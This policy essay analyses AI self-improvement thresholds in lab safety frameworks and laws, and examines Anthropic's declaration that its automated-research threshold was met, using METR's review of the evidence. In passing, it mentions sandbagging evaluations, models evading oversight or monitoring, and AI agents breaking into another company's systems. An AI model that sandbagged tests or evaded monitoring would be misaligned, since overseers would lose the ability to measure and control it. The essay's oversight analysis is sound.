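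After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI adopted the measure that best fits the words "safety and control". Staff have a fixed time to explain a serious alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is specific, applies during training as well as after release, and doesn't depend on competitors. OpenAI could make it part of the self-improvement threshold in the new framework, along with the safeguards against misalignment that it already requires for models at the High level in cybersecurity.

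## Who judges a crossing, and what the law adds

Principle 22 requires that self-improving systems "must be subject to" strict measures but doesn't specify who should impose them. At all three companies, the company's own staff decide whether its models have crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Laws in California, the European Union and New York add duties to publish and report, but none of them sets its own threshold for automated research.

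### Who decides at each company

At Anthropic, staff experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision only afterwards, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from competitors.

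The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power under this arrangement, because the officer interprets the policy, approves decisions under it, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that Anthropic has broken it. There are some checks. Staff can complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and Anthropic promises not to use its contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

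At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could change that. It takes advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate", so it can decide without them.

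Google DeepMind gives the decision to governance bodies within the company. The February 2025 version of its framework lists the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples.

### The objection that developers certify themselves

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. It claims that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. By its count, two outside organisations tested the model's abilities in biology and three in cybersecurity, including government institutes in both cases.

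OpenAI tracks only three categories, so the claim is less dramatic than it sounds. According to the essay, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging is not a tracked category, but a model that hid its research skills could be rated below the self-improvement threshold. Apollo therefore examined one thing that OpenAI's result depended on, even if nobody outside the company tested the research skills themselves.

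A system card covers one model, and the count may differ for later models. But the objection does not depend on the count, because OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when outside testing is worthwhile. An outsider could therefore confirm one model's result and have no access to the next model.

Self-improvement is also harder for outsiders to test than most dangers. A biologist can learn a lot by questioning a model through an ordinary account, but measuring how much a model speeds up research requires access to the company's code, records and staff. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a company can provide such access.

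There is some evidence that companies will rule against their own interests. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, although this meant restricting a product it wanted to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they reached a threshold for AI research, but neither had to stop anything as a result. The real test would be OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, and an independent judge would be most useful there, because declaring that threshold met would oblige the company to halt further development.

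The essay calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic accepts much of this in RSP 3.4, where it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic makes both decisions about its own models.

### When Anthropic must accept an external review

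Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review of any Risk Report.

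The reviewers must know how tests of AI can mislead, and they need a reason to be candid. Neither they nor their organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their findings, including whether the redactions hid anything important to their disagreements with the company.

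This is a serious form of review, but the obligation begins late. Its first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion, so the rule does not guarantee an outside opinion on the most important question, whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has done more than the rule requires, since METR reviewed its August report before the company had declared a crossing.

The timetable adds to the delay, because reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments may therefore appear 37 days after the board has seen it. If an internal model turns out to be much riskier than its predecessors, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the rule on external review mentions only the Risk Reports published every three to six months. As the rule is worded, a newly crossed threshold could go without a required review for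 several months, and the reviewers have no power to stop anything.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Automated AI research is not on the list, so the law covers it only where it could lead to one of the listed harms.

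SB 53 covers internal deployment. A developer's framework must deal with risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

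The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This puts some limit on self-certification, because a company would risk a penalty if it knew its model could evade its control and publicly denied it.

But SB 53 obliges developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, and they can write one for the law and another for their own use. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its RSP. Similarly, OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet baseline legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework can go further. A company that ignored a threshold that appears only in its voluntary policy would therefore not necessarily break the law. This separation is defensible, because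 companies would promise less if every voluntary promise became enforceable.

OpenAI's legal document does cover the risk of losing control of a model, which its voluntary policy plays down. It divides this risk into three tiers. A model in the highest tier does most complex projects better than the best human experts, works by itself for long periods and can evade monitoring. One example is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to the self-replication that OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025. The company describes these tiers as exploratory where they do not concern self-improvement.

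The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the wording of Principle 22. Its signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-improvement, self-replication and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible sources of that risk. Signatories set their own risk tiers but must generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

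Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, which could matter far more to it than California's fine.

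The code is weaker on internal deployment. Signatories must assess risks during development as well as after release, but the act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market. Those duties are less clear for a model that a company uses only for its own research.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, so it should cover internal use to a similar extent. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

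| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes, including models that get around oversight |
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | Assess and reduce risks, including loss of control | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | During development; unclear for models never sold |
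| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, as in California |

None of these laws requires a developer to stop when AI takes over its research. They make it harder to hide a crossing or to have no plan for one, but they let the developer choose the threshold.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

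Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord. He also warned that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Pachocki's proposal for a common measure

Two months later, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would apply to all the leading developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the first proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen.

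OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the text fragment that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments (e^0.99). A later model scored about 0.76, equivalent to choosing between 2.1 fragments, and Pachocki reports that this model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

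He expects further transformative abilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

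A limit on perplexity is attractive because it would apply no matter who did the research. Replacement thresholds and Anthropic's pace threshold both require a company to work out how much AI contributed, which is difficult. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. He also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of discoveries about initial training as early as 2027.

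The main weakness is that perplexity measures only a model's initial training. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. Pachocki admits that such reasoning does not lower perplexity. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without crossing it.

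Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into fragments differently and use different test sets. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's models because the two companies divide text the same way and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test set, on which MAI-2 Base scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called that access a special case and suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which does not depend on how a model divides text. InfoCom reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

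Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.40, the same fall would remove only a quarter. Developers would therefore be agreeing to a limit without knowing how large a step it represented.

Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. It would work best alongside other measures, including tests of finished models. Publishing the scores is worthwhile even without a limit, since a sudden fall would be hard to explain away. Anthropic has not published its scores. Mowshowitz urges it to, but thinks securities law may make that difficult so soon after the company's stock market listing in November.

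### OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on Pachocki's idea. OpenAI proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said these limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models.

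The first principle goes further than anything in OpenAI's current framework. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, good safeguards are not enough to justify unlimited progress. The second principle is closer to the three existing frameworks, except that every developer would use the same thresholds.

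InfoCom pointed out that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that interpreting the standards will require judgement. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but do not suggest how. Perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, also fits their first principle badly. OpenAI published no human score for comparison, so perplexity cannot be used to measure how far a model is ahead of people.

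### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei published his own proposals a few hours earlier on the same day. Unlike OpenAI's leaders, he wants Congress to give the government the power to stop a developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarised. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

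- Developers assess the risks before a general release, and also when they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits models, and the authorities can block a release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
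- The authorities can block training or deployment if a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safeguards.

These principles would settle more of the questions that Principle 22 leaves open than any existing law does. They specify who has the duty, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach, and they cover internal use throughout. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, so states could still go further through measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

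The waiting period is the most direct attempt so far to limit recursive self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait between generations would allow at most six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own models, with an exception for safety research. That would allow up to 26 rounds a year, so for now its main value is giving researchers two weeks to study a new model. Amodei has said the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

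A waiting period limits the number of rounds of improvement but not the size of each one, and four very large rounds a year could still be too fast. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough to trigger it. The law would need to measure improvement from the last model to complete the wait, and to cover versions that a company uses before it declares their training finished.

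Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that the first three principles would have enough force. A company could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements but reveals little, and tests achieve nothing if nobody acts on the results. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The power to block a model would partly address his concerns if the regulator had the expertise and independence to use it.

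Other critics worry about that regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. That danger is a good reason for clear legal procedures, which Amodei also wants. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports Le Pogam's objection that established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. This danger is smaller if the rules apply only near the frontier, but a company catching up would still have to meet requirements that the leaders had helped to design.

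Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Trump has used competition with China as an argument for lighter rules, while Amodei would respond to it by tightening export controls so that American companies can move more carefully.

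Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but the White House could still resist a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Until a law passes, Anthropic can change its 14-day wait whenever it likes.

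## Anthropic's November 2026 statement that its threshold was met

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. On 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's staff spent most of the time between the two statements examining the company's internal data. Readers can use their findings to check Anthropic's claim against the wording of RSP 3.4.

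### From August to November

In February, Anthropic had argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the published version. In June, Anthropic wrote in a system card that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, was still "well below the capability level of our human engineers" in AI research.

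Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, but Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

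The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* observes that Anthropic's August report already showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, though short of the "doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" that Anthropic was looking for. The company also disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. It did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing its development overall, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

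METR reviewed the August report and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. METR, which had seen both the private and public versions, said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It published its prospectus on 26 October, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), and filed an amendment on 2 November, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. In an amendment, almost certainly this one, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report,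 explains that the warning was about future models. Anthropic had not found any current model to be over the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly, and might fail to do so again.

METR published its findings three days later. On 9 November Anthropic released new versions of Claude, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. The next day it declared the threshold met. It also filed a second amendment that day that set a price range for its shares, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) recounts.

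| Date in 2026 | Event | Pace of progress, or position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's second Risk Report | Less than twice the pace without AI; threshold not met |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | Anthropic may soon meet the threshold; no current model found to be over it |
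| 5 November | METR's report | About 1.9 times |
| 10 November | Anthropic's statement | Threshold met |

The steady rise across the table's three estimates is weak evidence that progress sped up between September and November. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it also included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. At least part of the increase therefore came from better data about the same period.

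### How METR measured the pace

METR's staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The company gave them data on its models' initial training and reinforcement learning, and on the computing power used for each. It also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the acceleration, its forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. This list comes from METR's own text, which *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch) reproduces in German.

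METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also judged from all its evidence that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR restates this finding as Anthropic having made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

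The unreleased models were important to this result. The Indian Express reports that METR included Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, respectively. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had pointed out that the apparent speedup depended heavily on one model, Mythos. That model might have resulted from an unusually large increase in computing power, and Anthropic might not be able to sustain such increases. This doubt was reasonable at the time, but three more models on the steeper line make it much less convincing, and METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

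The estimate could still be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison. If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing point after seeing the scores, that would exaggerate the change, because almost any uneven line looks steeper after some point.

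The 1.9 figure could also be too low for the present, because it is an average for the whole year since October 2025, and METR thought AI's contribution had grown during that time. If the pace had risen steadily from its old level to average 1.9 times that level, it would have reached 2.8 times by the end of the year. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the line as suddenly becoming about twice as steep around October 2025, which fits a single jump better than a steady rise.

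### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and stressed that this number was very uncertain. The reasoning it could publish works largely by elimination. METR ruled out computing power. It thought a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none could explain why it had lasted so long.

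Elimination is a weak way to estimate AI's share of the acceleration, because analysts attribute to AI whatever they fail to identify, including several small improvements that no single explanation covers. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of it from the published report. AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration, given how heavily Anthropic's researchers use it, but the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement.

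The staff surveys provide little support for the number. METR called the 12-fold productivity estimates very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

Code volume is also weak evidence. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each line was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic could still have been right in August that progress had not doubled, since progress can lag behind researchers' output.

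### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Under the terms of the investigation, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on the removed material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

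Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the speedup were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could help other companies go faster too.

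The second reason is a good one. If a particular way of using AI doubles the pace of progress, publishing it would probably increase the danger METR was investigating. But that reason only justifies keeping the details from the public and competitors. Anthropic could have let a second independent group see everything and report whether it agreed with METR. A second review would have been especially useful because METR's own researchers disagreed on some points, and much of the evidence Anthropic removed was open to several interpretations.

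METR is more independent than a paid consultant because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work. However, it depends on AI companies for access to their models and for free use of them, which could make it reluctant to offend a company. In this case, though, it published a conclusion less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own August report.

### The clauses of RSP 3.4 applied to the numbers

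Anthropic had not met the clause on replacing researchers, because its staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet by itself make the most important contributions to model training. This is consistent with Zinner's report that Anthropic relied on the clause about speed.

To meet the speed clause, Anthropic has to progress at double the higher of two baselines, one of which is its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true multiple could be well below or above double. The multiple would be lower if Anthropic had improved faster during some earlier stretch of at least three model generations. If that stretch had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, for example, the multiple would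 be about 1.6.

The other baseline is how fast Anthropic would be progressing now without AI's help. METR's two central estimates give a rough figure. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 9 points, or 7.2 points, Anthropic would gain 11.8 points a year without it. The current rate is about 1.6 times that, which is clearly less than double.

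The table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's interval and for other possible shares. It shows Anthropic's rate of progress as a multiple of what it would be without AI.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI caused 50% of the acceleration | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

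Only two of the nine combinations reach 2, both at the top of the interval. The calculation is somewhat biased against the claim that Anthropic had met the threshold, because it attributes all progress before October 2025 to people. If AI already supplied 2 of the original 10 points, the rate without AI would now be 9.8 points and the multiple would be 1.9. The observed pace was therefore close to the threshold at best, and the central estimates put it below.

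Anthropic must also find that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A share well below 80% would be enough. But RSP 3.4 distinguishes automated research from a general rise in productivity, and people at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant. The more sensible reading is that this use counts as automated research, because an assistant that writes the code and runs the experiments is doing research work, even if a person chose the experiments. Someone could still argue that such an assistant is just a better tool.

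The last condition is that further acceleration seems likely. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. According to McCandlish, METR thought that development "could, by default, accelerate further". "Could" would have been enough under the April wording of the RSP, but it falls short of the "seems likely" that Anthropic adopted in July.

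METR's observations, then, could be read as showing that Anthropic had not quite met the threshold. But Anthropic may also declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling. In the example above, progress would have to reach 23.6 points a year, twice the rate without AI, so AI's contribution would have to rise from 7.2 points to 11.8, or by nearly two-thirds. That increase is plausible for the next few models because staff estimates of their own productivity had doubled in a few months, though those estimates are poor evidence of its size. Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met on this basis was reasonable, and better than waiting for a measurement that could confirm the acceleration only after it had happened.

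Ajeya Cotra of METR reached a firmer conclusion from her reading of the report and the RSP. According to Mowshowitz, she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She may have been right, since METR's broader estimate was a round figure of two and some of her colleagues had seen the unredacted evidence. The disagreement also shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. If the only comparison were with the previous trend, the difference between 1.9 and 2 would hardly matter.

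### A company over the threshold without a model over it

Anthropic declared the threshold met about a week after telling investors that it had not found that any current model exceeded it. Mythos 5.2 was released in between, but RSP 3.4 does not require Anthropic to name a model that has crossed the threshold. A company that expects its next models to double the pace can meet the threshold even if all its released models are below it.

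This is odd but not contradictory, because speed is a property of a research organisation, not of any single model. But it causes a problem for the duties in the policy that depend on a particular model. Anthropic has to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that the company has concluded is over the threshold. If it has not reached that conclusion about any model, the duty does not apply, even though it has announced that it met the threshold.

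The conditional promises to delay are wider. They apply when Anthropic has a model over the threshold or is about to have one, so a statement based on expected models should trigger them. Whether Anthropic must then delay depends on its competitors. It could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close, because OpenAI was also speeding up and had announced an automated research intern in September. It also lacked strong evidence that every competitor was well protected, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only four months earlier. Anthropic therefore probably had no firm duty to stop anything.

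Anthropic could therefore announce the first crossing of an AI research threshold and remain free to continue. The announcement was not necessarily dishonest, since METR's central estimates would have allowed Anthropic to avoid attention by saying that it had not yet reached double the rate. But the gap in the outside review rule is a defect, because the review could be postponed indefinitely if the crossing is always attributed to the next generation of models. Anthropic should treat its most capable internal model as over the threshold from the day it declares the threshold met.

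### Selling shares in a company that may improve itself

The share sale gave Anthropic reasons to be both frank and cautious. Companies can face lawsuits if they hide serious risks from investors, so the prospectus was a natural place to warn about a threshold. But Anthropic also wanted to raise money, which was a reason for caution. Observer reports that Anthropic and its selling shareholders hoped for up to $64.4 billion from the public offering, and that business partners had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares.

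Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the company's business plan. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it did not achieve this. If so, an investor might see meeting the threshold as progress towards a commercial goal as well as a reason for more care. An outsider cannot tell which mattered more to Anthropic, and this is a good reason not to leave the assessment to the company alone.

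In the amended prospectus, Anthropic also said that it did not currently expect to be able to safely have Claude design and build new frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. According to UA.News, the company was considering changing the RSP to keep people in control of this work. Such a rule would address the recursive process directly, whereas the present policy mostly covers it through security, record-keeping and reports. The rule would need to define "meaningful", because a person who approves an AI-designed training method without understanding it provides very little control.

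### What Anthropic did next

No version of the RSP later than 3.4 is known. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the RSP, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but that statement does not replace the analysis, because METR's published numbers alone do not clearly establish that the company had met it.

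At the end of November, Anthropic announced its most tangible response, a delay of about six weeks in the initial training of its next models. That is slightly longer than the 37 days the RSP allows for an outside review, so Anthropic could have used the time to get one voluntarily. At twice the old pace, a six-week delay holds back at most what would earlier have been 12 weeks of progress. The real effect is smaller because later stages of training and other research could continue. The delay also came too late to affect Mythos 5.2.

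A much longer delay would be expensive. In the second amendment, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027, an average of about $8 billion every six weeks. These contracts give the company a strong financial reason to carry on, although the $8 billion is not the cost of the delay, because the same chips also serve paying customers.

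Anthropic went ahead with its other plans. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that it intended to set its share price on 18 November and begin trading the next day. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were its first frontier releases since Amodei called for slower progress in September. The company said the models had passed rigorous safety and alignment tests and that it had developed new tools to evaluate them and monitor them after release.

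### Critics and sceptics

The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic on 18 November, the day the company planned to price its shares. Its complaint about missing "tripwires" is right about the consequences of meeting a threshold. RSP 2.2 would have required Anthropic to stop training after a dramatic acceleration if it lacked adequate safeguards, whereas under RSP 3.4 the company met a similar threshold and chose its own response. The two thresholds are not identical, so it is uncertain whether the old one would have applied in November.

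Mowshowitz thought METR's results were unsurprising and the situation grim. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. The extrapolation deserves little weight because METR measured one rate before October 2025 and one after it, and two rates are not enough to predict whether the rate will change again or by how much. It is also unclear how quickly AI could take over the decisions that people still make.

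Rodriguez has a more modest worry, that there is less and less time to check each model before the next one arrives. This is already a problem at twice the old pace. If Anthropic used to have ten weeks to study a model before the next comparable advance, it now has about five, and can do only half as much testing unless its testing has sped up too.

Mowshowitz was more generous about Anthropic's openness, writing in his close reading, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in August that it did not have to reveal. The invitation to METR was another example of this openness. Anthropic gave outsiders the data they needed to contradict its August assessment, let them publish their disagreement less than two weeks before its planned price date, and then changed its position.

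### The eight questions in this case

Principle 22 leaves open questions about ability, measurement, baseline and speed, which Anthropic answered for this case. It used a broad index of abilities, so excellence at a single game would hardly affect the result. It compared the growth of that index with a past rate and with an estimated rate without AI, and it looked for a doubling. The estimated rate without AI is the weakest of these answers, since it depends on how much AI had already contributed before October 2025.

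The threshold bound only Anthropic. Another developer could have progressed just as fast without announcing anything, and only an investigation like METR's would have revealed it. The policy did not require Anthropic to introduce any specific new control on 10 November. Anthropic chose to delay some training, but another company in the same position could have complied by publishing its next Risk Report on time.

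The case partly answered the question of who judges. METR measured the pace and Anthropic made the decision, which is better than the company doing both. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and its leaders will keep a great deal of power after the listing. According to Observer, Amodei and his six co-founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with employees' support.

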